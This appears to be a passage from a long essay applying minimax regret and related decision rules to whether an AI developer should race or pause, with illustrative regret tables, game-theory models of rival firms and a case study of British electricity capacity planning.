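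Carlsmith's greatest concern is that international restraint would concentrate power over AI, but he also counts concentrated power among the risks of AI development in general. An analyst who adds a column for tyranny after a pause should therefore consider adding one for tyranny after a race, in which the winning developer seizes control. If racing is worth 5 in that column and pausing is worth 90, racing has a regret of 85. This doesn't change the verdict, because racing already has a regret of 90 in another column. Adding a column in which a pause leads to a tyranny worth 5 would reverse the verdict.

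## Rivals who react and policies that wait for a signal

The running example treats "rivals build" and "rivals abstain" as states, as if rivals had settled their plans before the developer chose between racing and pausing. But a rival might build because the developer raced, or stop because it paused, in which case the developer's choice helps determine which state is actual. The regrets in the table can then be based on the wrong outcomes. When alignment is hard and rivals abstain, racing is worth 30 and pausing 90 in the four-column table, so racing has a regret of 60. If racing would have provoked those rivals into building, it would have been worth only 20, and its regret would be 70.

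### Jeffrey's disarmament argument

Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* warns against this mistake with an example about nuclear weapons. A country must decide whether to arm or disarm, and the columns of its table are war and peace. Disarming is better in both columns, so it seems to be the right choice whatever happens. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) explains that the argument depends only on that ranking, not on the exact utilities. Jeffrey points out that it also requires the probabilities of war and peace to be "the same, no matter which act is performed", a premise that anyone who believes in deterrence will reject.

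Some illustrative numbers show how the argument fails.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0 | 90 |
| Disarm | 20 | 100 |

Suppose the probability of war is 10 percent if the country arms and 50 percent if it disarms. Arming then has an expected utility of 81 and disarming 60, even though disarming is better in each column. An advocate of disarmament could answer that weapons make accidental war more likely, and that this cancels the benefit of deterrence. That would restore the missing premise that the choice doesn't affect the probability of war, but the table contains no evidence about what causes war.

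Minimax regret fails here for the same reason as the dominance argument. Disarming has no regret in either column and arming has a maximum regret of 20, so the rule recommends disarming no matter how well deterrence works. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* notes that choosing the dominant act is very bad advice in some problems. Its example of deciding whether to take an umbrella avoids the difficulty because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains.

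Jeffrey's solution was to let the probability of each state depend on the act. Someone who uses minimax regret because they have no credible probabilities can't do this. They can instead choose states that they can't influence, an approach Skyrms (1990) describes in Savage's framework in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. In the disarmament example, such a state describes how the adversary would respond to each act.

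| | War regardless | Peace regardless | War only if the country disarms | War only if the country arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of arming | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Utility of disarming | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Regret of arming | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Regret of disarming | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Disarming no longer dominates. Over the first three columns, arming has a maximum regret of 20 and disarming 70, so the verdict is to arm. Adding the fourth column, which covers accidents and adversaries who feel threatened by the weapons, raises arming's maximum regret to 100 and changes the verdict to disarm, so the disagreement about deterrence is now about which columns to include.

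Skyrms points out that identifying such states takes causal judgment, and influence is easy to confuse with correlation. Two developers who read the same evidence might pause on the same day without either affecting the other. Each pause would then be evidence of the other, but not its cause. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A predictor forecasts what the player will do and uses the forecast to decide whether to put $1 million in a box. The player chooses afterward, so the choice is evidence about the money but cannot change it. In a table of this kind, a rival whose pause only coincides with the developer's counts as one that abstains regardless of what the developer does.

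### Four kinds of rival

A rival that can build or abstain in response to the developer racing or pausing has four possible dispositions. A *committed builder* builds whatever the developer does, and a *committed abstainer* never builds. A *matcher* builds only if the developer races, and an *opportunist* builds only if the developer pauses. The developer's choice may change what the rival does, but it cannot change the rival's disposition.

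Each act's utilities come from the four-column table. Against a matcher, for example, the utility of racing comes from the column where rivals build, and the utility of pausing comes from the column where they abstain.

| Rival | Easy: race | Easy: pause | Gap | Hard: race | Hard: pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed builder | 90 | 20 | +70 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Committed abstainer | 100 | 90 | +10 | 30 | 90 | −60 |
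| Matcher | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 | 90 | −70 |
| Opportunist | 100 | 20 | +80 | 30 | 50 | −20 |

If alignment is easy, racing is better by 10 points when rivals abstain and by 70 when they build, so it appears to be the better act either way. But against a matcher, racing has no advantage because both acts are worth 90. If competition reduced the utility of racing from 90 to 85, pausing would be better against a matcher, just as arming can be better than disarming in Jeffrey's example.

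The minimax regret verdict depends on which rivals the table includes.

| Rivals included | Maximum regret of racing | Maximum regret of pausing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed builder and committed abstainer | 60 | 70 | Race |
| Committed builder, committed abstainer and matcher | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Committed abstainer and matcher | 70 | 10 | Pause |
| All four | 70 | 80 | Race |

The first row has the same regrets as the original four-column table, which was correct only for rivals who ignore what the developer does. Adding a matcher makes racing look worse, because a developer that races when alignment is hard misses the chance of a joint pause. Pausing looks worse when an opportunist is added, since pausing when alignment is easy gives the rival a reason to build.

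Warning shots raise the same difficulty. The six-column table has a column in which alignment is hard, rivals abstain and a warning comes, but if the developer pauses there, nobody is building a system that could cause the warning. The column makes sense only if "warning" means that dangerous systems, if anyone built them, would cause a survivable incident before a catastrophe. This reading leaves the utilities unchanged. If the hard columns for all four rivals are split by whether a warning would come, racing has a maximum regret of 90 and pausing has 80, so minimax regret favors pausing again.

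### Which rivals are realistic?

Recent work in game theory gives most support to committed builders and matchers. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology and choose when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When this risk is low compared with the profits from further development, a firm is a committed builder and keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firm is a matcher and prefers to stop if its rival also stops, but not otherwise.

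A firm becomes willing to stop once the yearly risk of disaster reaches the rate at which its profits would grow if it continued while its rival's technology stayed the same. If that rate were 20 percent, the firm would continue at a yearly risk of 10 percent but would be willing to stop at 30 percent. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone.

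In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause or slowdown if all their competitors joined in. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would slow down only if the others did. The statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a firm that intended to keep building regardless could say the same thing without giving anything up. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

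A second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), lets firms change speed or resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced technology is ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10 percent a year if they raced, and safety research advances at 40 percent of full development speed. If the firms kept pace with safety research instead, their profits would grow 4 percent a year. Racing would add 6 percentage points of growth, so keeping pace would be at least as good for both firms if the risk from racing was equivalent to a constant 6 percent a year or more.

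That doesn't guarantee the firms will slow down. At low risk, they race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. These results assume that firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about the damage to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

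The running example gives a similar result if the rival has the same utilities as the developer and maximizes expected utility. Let *e* be the rival's probability that alignment is easy. If the developer races, the rival gains from building when 70*e* exceeds 30(1 − *e*), which means *e* is above 30 percent. If the developer pauses, the rival gains from building only when 10*e* exceeds 60(1 − *e*), which means *e* is above about 86 percent. So the rival is a committed abstainer below 30 percent, a matcher between 30 and about 86 percent, and a committed builder above that, but it is never an opportunist.

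There is still some reason to include opportunists. Fudenberg and Koh mention older models of research races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. Such a rival might give up if the developer races and return if the developer pauses. The model by Roussel and colleagues also includes weaker countries that race to overtake a leader that pauses, though these countries might have raced anyway.

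If only committed builders and matchers are realistic, racing and pausing tie, each with a maximum regret of 70. They still tie if the rival knows how hard alignment is and builds regardless when it is easy but matches when it is hard, because that leaves only two columns, with gaps of +70 and −70. The game theory therefore makes some rivals more plausible than others but doesn't settle the verdict.

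The same rival may also change its behavior as it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level, and only then joins in the restraint. A leading developer that saw its rival building during a pause might conclude that it faced a committed builder, even if the rival was willing to stop once it drew level. The utility of 20 for pausing is based on the rival going on to take the lead and dictate terms. If the rival would stop when it drew level, pausing would be worth more than 20 and the regret from pausing would be lower.

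Trust also affects how a rival behaves. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. If both firms think this likely enough, they race until disaster even when neither is crazy. With more trust, they might either race or stop at once, and with high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. A developer's past conduct can therefore help determine whether its rival is a matcher. The table has to describe the rival as it is when the developer chooses, and list any attempt to build trust as a separate act, so that the rival's disposition stays outside the developer's influence.

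### What the developer learns afterwards

The regrets so far count every shortfall, including those the developer never discovers. Bonanno's version of the rule counts only shortfalls that people know about, so an act's regret depends on what the act reveals.

In Savage's omelet problem, a cook who throws away the sixth egg unbroken never learns whether it was good. What an AI developer learns also depends on whether it races or pauses. If it races, it will eventually discover whether alignment was hard, but if its rival also builds, it may never know whether the rival would have stopped had it paused instead. If both pause, the developer learns neither how hard alignment is nor how the rival would have responded to a race.

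One way to apply this idea to two acts is to count only the smallest shortfall consistent with what the developer has learned. The table below shows the results for a committed builder, a committed abstainer and a matcher, assuming that the developer sees whether its rival builds and that alignment's difficulty becomes clear if anyone builds.

| What the developer does and learns | Possible rivals | Possible shortfalls | Counted regret |
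|---|---|---|---|
| Races; alignment is easy | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Races; alignment is hard and the rival abstains | Abstainer | 60 | 60 |
| Races; alignment is hard and the rival builds | Builder or matcher | 30 or 70 | 30 |
| Pauses; the rival abstains | Abstainer or matcher | 0 or 10 | 0 |
| Pauses; alignment is easy and the rival builds | Builder | 70 | 70 |
| Pauses; alignment is hard and the rival builds | Builder | 0 | 0 |

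Under the ordinary rule, racing and pausing tied at a maximum regret of 70 for these three rivals. Racing's maximum regret is now 60 and pausing's is still 70, so the verdict changes to racing. The change comes from the third row, where a developer that races cannot be sure that pausing would have stopped its rival, so it counts a regret of 30 even if the true shortfall was 70.

The result depends on what rivals reveal. If a committed builder kept its results secret, a developer that paused would not know whether alignment was easy, so it could not be sure that it should have raced. Pausing would then have no counted regret, and the verdict would change to pausing.

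Bonanno shows that a decision maker of this kind prefers less information to more. This would give a government that wanted to race a reason not to investigate whether its rivals were willing to stop, and a government that wanted to pause a reason not to find out whether the pause was necessary. The model is a poor basis for public policy, though it may be a fair account of how people avoid blame. An avoidable disaster does the same harm whether or not anyone learns that it was avoidable. If racing led to human extinction, the largest mistake in the table would not count, because nobody would be left to learn of it.

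Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, handle unresolved outcomes differently. They compare what a person received with each outcome the rejected option might have given, and average the results. A loss can then count even if the person never learns exactly what the rejected option would have produced. But the average requires probabilities, so the calculations that follow return to ordinary regret.

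### Pausing until rivals build

A developer could also pause at first, monitor its rivals, and start racing if it saw them building. The next table lists illustrative utilities for this policy in each of the six original states.

| State | Racing | Pausing | Pausing unless rivals are seen to build | Regret of the conditional policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, rivals abstain | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
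| Easy, rivals build | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Hard, rivals abstain, warning | 60 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Hard, rivals abstain, no warning | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Hard, rivals build, warning | 40 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Hard, rivals build, no warning | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

If rivals abstain, the policy amounts to a pause. If they build, it scores 20 points less than racing from the beginning when alignment is easy, because it starts late, and 20 points less than staying out when alignment is hard, because it joins the race. Its maximum regret is therefore only 20, against 90 for racing and 70 for pausing. That is small enough to meet Savage's condition for accepting the minimax regret rule, which the choice between racing and pausing did not meet.

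Once rivals are seen to build, only the world-states in which they build remain, and minimax regret favors racing, as planned. The plan therefore avoids dynamic inconsistency, in which minimax regret can recommend a plan and later recommend abandoning it.

The policy also does well against a rival that reacts. A matcher abstains when it sees the developer pause, so the developer never needs to race. When the table includes committed builders, committed abstainers and matchers, the policy's maximum regret is still 20, compared with 70 each for racing and pausing.

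It matters that the developer pauses first. If it instead raced until it saw its rival stop, a matcher would keep building too, and each would wait for the other. If alignment was hard, the developer would get 20 when pausing would have given 90, a regret of 70. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second. Faster detection can at first make cooperation harder, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

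#### When the signal fails

The conditional policy's low regret depends on detecting what rivals do. If a rival builds undetected, the policy yields the same utility as an ordinary pause. When alignment is easy, that utility is 20, whereas racing would have yielded 90. Adding a column for this case raises the policy's maximum regret from 20 to 70, the same as pausing, while racing's maximum regret stays at 90.

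Someone who trusts the monitoring could average over detected and undetected building instead. If monitoring catches 90 percent of rivals, the policy is worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 when alignment is easy and rivals build. Its regret there is 25, still much better than pausing. With a separate column for undetected building, its regret is 70 whether monitoring catches 90 percent of rivals or 99.9 percent. Spending more on inspections would not change the verdict unless it made undetected building impossible.

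Detection may also come late. A rival discovered halfway through its project would leave the developer with between 20 and 70 points, depending on how much of the lead had already gone. In *Racing to Ruin*, the time it takes to notice that a rival has stopped is random and has no upper limit. If noticing secret building worked the same way, better monitoring would make long delays rare but not impossible. A table with a separate column for each delay would still include columns in which the discovery came too late to help.

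Late detection is a realistic concern because AI companies have built more than they have released. In a variant of their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals cannot see a firm's new capability until the firm deploys it. A longer delay before deployment lets the firm build a larger lead before anyone can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The LessWrong argument about secret defection relies on an extreme case in which the hidden lead becomes permanent before anyone notices it.

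Monitoring can also wrongly report that rivals are building, which leads the developer to race when everyone else has stopped. If alignment is hard and no warning would come, pausing would have been worth 90, and racing could end in catastrophe. Unless the developer discovers the error in time to get at least 20 points, its regret exceeds 70 and pausing becomes the minimax regret choice. A false alarm can therefore weaken the case for the policy more than a missed rival can, although the debate over verifying a pause focuses on rivals who cheat.

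### How another act can change the order

Adding the conditional policy doesn't change the regret of racing or pausing in any of the original six columns, because it is never better than both of them. Adding other policies can change how racing and pausing rank against each other, since minimax regret violates expansion consistency. The table with committed builders, committed abstainers and matchers can illustrate this, because racing and pausing start tied at 70. Suppose monitoring is too poor for the conditional policy, but the developer has two other options.

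The first is a pact, under which the developer pauses, accepts inspections and invites its rival to pool safety research. A matcher accepts the invitation. If alignment is hard, the shared research makes the pact worth 95, five points more than an ordinary pause. In every other state, the inspections make it worth five points less than an ordinary pause.

The second option is to race together with allies. If alignment is easy, this is worth 95 when the rival builds, because the allies' combined resources help the developer stay ahead, and 90 when the rival abstains. If alignment is hard, it is worth only 10, because more developers are building dangerous systems.

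| Available acts | Racing | Pausing | Pact | Allied race | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or pause | 70 | 70 | | | Tie |
| Race, pause or pact | 75 | 70 | 75 | | Pause |
| Race, pause or allied race | 70 | 75 | | 80 | Race |
| All four acts | 75 | 75 | 80 | 85 | Tie between racing and pausing |

The numbers are maximum regrets. The pact raises racing's regret because it improves on the best result against a matcher when alignment is hard. The allied race raises pausing's regret because it improves on the best result against a committed builder when alignment is easy. Minimax regret never selects either option, but including one of them determines whether racing or pausing wins.

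Adding new acts cannot always reverse the ranking of racing and pausing. In the original six-column table, pausing is always worth at least 20 on a scale that ends at 100, so its maximum regret cannot exceed 80. Racing already has a maximum regret of 90, and new acts cannot lower it. Pausing therefore ranks above racing in that table whatever acts are added, although a third act may rank above both.

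A new act may also require new columns, because rivals can respond to it differently. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to maintain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Some rivals that build whether the developer races or merely pauses might back down under such a threat, and others might not. The other three types of rival split in the same way, so adding a third act turns four types into eight, which makes sixteen columns once alignment can be easy or hard. An analyst who adds the threat to the menu but keeps the old columns implicitly assumes how each type of rival would respond to it.

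## Possibilities left out of the table

An analyst can shorten a regret table by merging possibilities into broader columns or by omitting them. A merged possibility still affects the utilities in its column, while an omitted one has no effect. In the four-column table, "hard, rivals abstain" covers cases with and without a warning shot. Racing's regret there is 30 + 60*q*, where *q* is the probability that no warning comes. Deleting the no-warning case from the six-column table leaves a regret of 30, the same as in the merged column if *q* were 0. Omitting a possibility is therefore equivalent to merging it with another and giving it zero probability.

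That deletion changes the six-column verdict from pause to race, because racing's maximum regret falls from 90 to 30 while pausing's stays at 70. The LessWrong argument for secret defection likewise depended on leaving out the state in which the builder loses control. Readers often can't tell whether a state was left out or merged with another. For example, if racing is worth 60 in a column labelled "hard, rivals abstain", the analyst may have judged a warning to be certain, or may never have considered a catastrophe without one.

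### Lists that are too short or too long

Dominitz and Manski, in their paper on superintelligence, describe two errors that a realistic list of states would prevent. If the list is too short, a reasonable act can look dominated. Someone who lists only the two columns of the four-column table in which alignment is easy will find that racing is better in both, and will discard pausing before calculating any regrets. The list can also be too long, so that a dominated act looks reasonable. If good evidence showed that alignment was hard, pausing would dominate racing, but an analyst who ignored the evidence and kept all four columns would choose to race.

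This advice describes the errors but not how to avoid them. In a later paper, dated November 2026, Dominitz and Manski call it "too loose" and say it offers no operational way to proceed. One of them had once found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defined "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". Probabilities don't help to compare lists of different lengths either. They must sum to one, so adding a state with positive probability lowers the total probability of the old ones, even without new evidence against them.

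### Degrees of membership

The November paper proposes that a state need not be either in the table or out of it. Each state *s* gets a *degree of membership*, μ(*s*), between 0 and 1. The term comes from fuzzy set theory, which lets an object belong to a set to some degree. Ordinary decision theory is the special case in which every listed state has a membership of 1 and everything else has 0. Minimax regret then uses weighted regrets:

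weighted regret(*a*, *s*) = μ(*s*) × regret(*a*, *s*)

The decision maker finds each act's largest weighted regret and chooses the act for which it is smallest.

Dominitz and Manski apply the rule to a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Suppose monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill, and aggressive treatment is worth 0.7 either way. The doctor thinks the probability of illness is either 10 or 70 percent. Aggressive treatment has a regret of 0.2 at 10 percent, and monitoring has a regret of 0.4 at 70 percent, so ordinary minimax regret favors treatment. If the doctor gives the 70 percent figure a membership of 0.4, monitoring's weighted regret falls to 0.16 and the choice changes to monitoring.

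They ask a reasonable decision rule to have three properties:

- *Respect for weak dominance*: if one act is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in at least one, the rule does not rank it lower.
- *Irrelevance of states with zero membership*: utilities in those states do not affect the choice.
- *Respect for degree of membership*: if the rule selects an act that is best in some state, it still selects an act that is best in that state when the state's membership rises and nothing else changes.

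Weighted minimax regret has all three. A dominated act has at least as much regret as the act that dominates it in every state that counts, and multiplying both regrets by the same membership preserves the order. The property permits ties, so it is weaker than the dominance condition in Gustafsson's theorem, which minimax regret violates. A state with zero membership has a weighted regret of 0, and since no regret is lower than 0, it can't raise any act's maximum. The third property holds because an act that is best in a state has no regret there. Raising that state's membership leaves its weighted regret at 0 and can only increase the weighted regrets of acts that are not best there. (If two acts tie, the decision maker also has to break the tie the same way each time.)

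Weighted maximin, which multiplies each utility by its state's membership and picks the act with the highest minimum, can fail the second and third properties. Ordinary maximin favors pausing in the six-column table. But adding an impossible state, with a membership of 0, gives both acts a lowest weighted utility of 0, so weighted maximin ranks them equally.

Weighted maximin violates the third property in the two-column table. Racing is worth 95 and pausing 55 if alignment is easy, and they are worth 25 and 70 if it is hard. Suppose hard alignment has a membership of 1 and easy alignment only 0.25. The lowest weighted utilities are then 23.75 for racing and 13.75 for pausing, so weighted maximin favors racing. Raising the membership of easy alignment to 1 changes them to 25 and 55, so the rule now favors pausing, even though racing is the better act when alignment is easy.

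Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with utilities that are all negative, but their example doesn't work. Raising a state's membership lowers a negative weighted utility, but their inequalities require it to rise. Weighted maximin does have the third property when every utility is negative. Its real weakness is that the choice depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. With easy alignment at 0.25, subtracting 100 from every utility in the two-column table changes the choice from racing to pausing, although the differences between outcomes stay the same. Weighted minimax regret avoids this problem because regrets are differences between utilities.

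### Membership in the running example

If racing's worst column in the six-column table (hard alignment, rivals abstain, no warning) has membership *m* and the others keep a membership of 1, racing's weighted regret there is 90*m*, compared with 70 for pausing in its own worst column. The verdict therefore changes from pause to race once *m* falls below 7/9, or about 0.78. An analyst can reverse the verdict while keeping the column in the table and still considering it fairly plausible.

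The membership of the other extreme column, where alignment is easy and rivals build, matters just as much. If it were 0.8, pausing's weighted regret would be 56, and racing would have the lower maximum weighted regret only if *m* fell below about 0.62. The choice depends only on the ratios between memberships, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

Membership can also break the tie at 100 that arises when an analyst keeps splitting states. If the state with easy alignment and a hostile rival has a membership of 0.8 and every other state has 1, pausing's maximum regret falls to 80 and pausing wins. If instead only the state in which a slower field would have avoided catastrophe has a membership of 0.8, racing's maximum regret falls to 90, which is its regret in another column, and racing wins. The most finely split table can therefore yield a verdict, but that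 verdict depends on which extreme state the analyst discounts.

### Membership and probability

Dominitz and Manski insist that membership is not probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so changing one means changing at least one other, whereas memberships can vary independently. Assigning probabilities also assumes that the list of states contains the true one, while membership expresses doubt about the list itself. Dominitz and Manski reject interpreting μ(*s*) as the probability that *s* is possible, because they want a theory for people who can't form credible probabilities.

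Only the ratios of memberships affect the verdict, so anyone with a finite table can rescale them to sum to one, like probabilities, without changing it. Lowering one membership while holding the others fixed is like lowering one probability and raising the others in proportion. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that if the decision maker adds up weighted utilities instead of looking for the largest weighted regret, dividing the memberships by their total gives ordinary expected utility.

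Probabilities and memberships differ when an analyst splits a state. Suppose each of the six columns has a probability of 1/6, and the analyst multiplies regrets by probabilities before taking the maximum. Racing's maximum is 15 and pausing's is about 11.7, so the verdict is to pause. Splitting racing's worst column into three equally likely columns, one for each kind of Norwegian winter, cuts the weighted regret in each to 5 and changes the verdict to racing. Memberships need not be divided, so each winter can keep a membership of 1, and the verdict is still to pause. Dominitz and Manski don't give a rule for memberships when states split, but weighted minimax regret is unaffected by duplicates only if each copy keeps the original's membership.

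The formula is older than Dominitz and Manski's paper. Halpern and Leung, in the 2013 paper with the cupcake robot, multiply each probability distribution's expected regret by a weight between 0 and 1. If each distribution assigns all its probability to a single state, this is the same calculation as weighting the states by membership. Their motive was similar too, since they complained that a set of distributions draws "a sharp boundary" between the possible and the impossible. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) treats ordinary regret as the special case in which all the weights are 1. Dominitz and Manski's proposal is more distinctive in how it treats possibilities that nobody has described.

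Halpern and Leung also explain how evidence could change the weights. Each hypothesis's weight becomes the probability it gave to the observation, divided by the highest probability any hypothesis gave to it. Initially, the robot gives full weight to both one and ten broken cupcakes, and checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. Suppose a passer-by then reports that the first 100 of the 1,000 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this was 90 percent with one broken cupcake and about 35 percent with ten, so the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The weighted regret of carrying on drops from 10,000 to about 3,900, so the robot now chooses to carry on.

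In the running example, an observation only 1.3 times as likely in pausing's worst column as in racing's would lower the relative weight of racing's worst column to 0.77, just enough to change the verdict to race. But Halpern and Leung consider this method appropriate only when a stable process generates the observations, which is doubtful when each generation of AI systems differs from the last. For weighted minimax regret, Dominitz and Manski instead use a framework in which the decision maker chooses a procedure before seeing any data, so the data should not alter the memberships.

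It remains unclear how anyone would decide between a membership of 0.7 and one of 0.8. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask real decision makers for their memberships and see how they use them. One could ask the developer what regret in a fully possible state would concern it as much as a regret of 90 in racing's worst column. An answer of 63 would imply a membership of 0.7. But in a two-act problem, comparing that 63 with pausing's 70 decides between racing and pausing, so asking the developer for the crucial membership already amounts to asking for the verdict.

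### A column for everything else

Choosing carefully which states to include in the table can't help with a possibility that nobody has listed. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that there are hypotheses "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because nothing in our experience resembles them. Dominitz and Manski mention a model of the US Federal Reserve by the economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent, who had to specify how likely the central bank considered each of three theories of the economy in 1959. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to place both in a *residual state*, a catch-all column for possibilities nobody has described.

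The residual state *r* has its own membership, μ(*r*). Its utilities are unknown, since otherwise it would be an ordinary column, but the decision maker may be able to limit how far apart the acts could be. Let *H* be the most by which racing could fall short of pausing in the residual state, and *K* the most by which pausing could fall short of racing. The largest weighted regrets are then

racing: the larger of *R*(race) and μ(*r*)*H*

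pausing: the larger of *R*(pause) and μ(*r*)*K*

where *R* is the act's largest weighted regret over the described states. If racing wins among those states, pausing replaces it when μ(*r*)*H* exceeds both *R*(pause) and μ(*r*)*K*. The residual state makes no difference if its membership or the possible losses are small enough.

The four-column table favors racing, which has a maximum regret of 60 against 70 for pausing. Pausing becomes the choice if racing's weighted regret in the residual state, μ(*r*)*H*, exceeds 70 and pausing has no comparable regret there. On a scale from 0 to 100, *H* cannot be more than 100, so the residual state needs a membership above 0.7, nearly as high as that of the states the analyst has described. If racing's regret in an unforeseen disaster could be no more than 60, no membership would be high enough. If the scale has no upper limit, a tiny membership could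 be enough. For example, an *H* of 10,000 would change the verdict at any membership above 0.007.

### Which act is the safe one?

Dominitz and Manski use the residual state to interpret the *precautionary principle*, which favors safe options over those that could bring nasty surprises. They follow the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012) applies the principle when a regulator understands the consequences of one option well but those of another depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks makes the second option look better than it is. In the notation above, *K* is zero, because the safe option is never worse in the residual state, and *H* is large.

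Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, illustrate this with a regulator who must approve or reject a project. Judged by the known risks, the project should be approved, and a study to look for further hazards seems pointless because no finding the regulator can foresee would change the decision. But earlier projects have gone wrong because of hazards nobody had considered, so the regulator has reason to suspect there are others. The strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every strategy open to unfavorable surprises, provided there is a *secure rule*, a course of action that avoids them. Here, the secure rule is to reject the project without a study, because the cost of a study would be wasted if it revealed a serious hazard.

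Grant and Quiggin consider that too cautious, so they also propose a modified form, which permits a strategy if it has a fallback that limits the damage. The regulator can then pay for a study and approve the project only if no serious hazard appears. In their model, this does better than the strong form if an unfavorable surprise is less likely than not. For AI development, the modified form would allow racing if the developer could detect a new danger and stop in time, which would be impossible if a catastrophe came without warning.

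The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because every course of action carries some risk. Grant and Quiggin agree that the principle may exclude every option if none is secure. A secure rule may have ordinary risks, so pausing isn't disqualified merely because its utility ranges from 20 to 90 in the running example, but it would have to be free of unfavorable surprises outside the described states.

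That is easier to believe of a six-month pause than of one lasting decades. A short pause leaves most institutions as they are, and governments can lift it if it turns out badly. Critics have already described some dangers of a long pause, such as a global police state, and an analyst should give these their own columns. But those dangers suggest that there may be others. Grant and Quiggin apply the same reasoning from experience to risky projects.

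Unforeseen outcomes can also be good. Grant and Quiggin discuss a funder choosing between a development project with predictable results and research projects that look less valuable on present knowledge. Their rule favors the best-looking research project as long as its expected net cost stays within a budget. The rule makes sense if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than the budget on average and tend to be worth more for projects that look better. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring great unforeseen benefits could treat racing as the research project, which would make *K* large.

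The next table adds a residual state with a membership of 0.8 to the four-column table.

| Most racing could lose (*H*) | Most pausing could lose (*K*) | Maximum weighted regret of racing | Maximum weighted regret of pausing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 70 | Pause |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | Pause |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 80 | 0 | 64 | 70 | Race |
| 80 | 100 | 64 | 80 | Race |

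Pausing wins only if the analyst assumes that the worst surprise from racing would be worse than the worst surprise from pausing. One argument for that assumption is that extinction is permanent, while people might recover from a mistaken pause. But a lead lost to a hostile rival might be permanent too. If nobody can defend a limit on either loss below the top of the scale, *H* and *K* are both 100. The four-column verdict is then to race if the residual state's membership is below 0.7, and a tie if it is 0.7 or higher.

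## What happened when British electricity planners used minimax regret

British electricity planners have used minimax regret, which they call *least worst regret*, since at least 2015. National Grid ran the electricity system then, and its successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), still uses the rule. The planners have used it to help decide how much generating capacity Britain should buy and which parts of the transmission network to reinforce. Their published figures show how the list of scenarios affects the rule's recommendations.

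### Buying generating capacity

Each year the operator advises the government on how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. The government buys most of it at an auction four years ahead and tops it up at a second auction one year ahead. In the regret table, the acts are amounts of capacity. The columns are scenarios for how supply and demand might develop, and *sensitivities*, which are variants such as a colder winter or less renewable generation.

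Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, examines National Grid's 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019–20. National Grid used five main scenarios and 14 sensitivities, and calculated the yearly cost of each amount of capacity in each column:

cost = £49,000 × capacity in megawatts + £17,000 × expected shortage in megawatt-hours

At these prices, an extra gigawatt (GW) costs £49 million a year, and being one gigawatt short for an hour costs £17 million. The extra gigawatt is worth buying if supply would otherwise fall short for more than about 2.9 hours a year, which is close to the official reliability standard of three hours. Each column has a best amount of capacity, and buying more or less than that causes regret.

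National Grid recommended 47.9 GW. It had considered only 19 amounts, each just large enough to meet the reliability standard in one of the columns. When Zachary allowed any amount, the answer was 47.8 GW. Two sensitivities outside the five main scenarios determined that answer: "Slow Progression Low Demand", which needed the least capacity, and "Consumer Power Cold", which needed the most.

One of the main scenarios came from the government's energy department. National Grid left it out of the final analysis because the company's recommendation had to be independent of government. The table below shows the capacity recommendation each method would produce with and without that scenario.

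| Method | With the department's scenario | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 47.8 GW | 47.8 GW |
| Lowest average cost, main scenarios equally likely | 47.7 GW | 48.0 GW |
| Lowest average cost, all scenarios and sensitivities equally likely | 48.0 GW | 48.1 GW |

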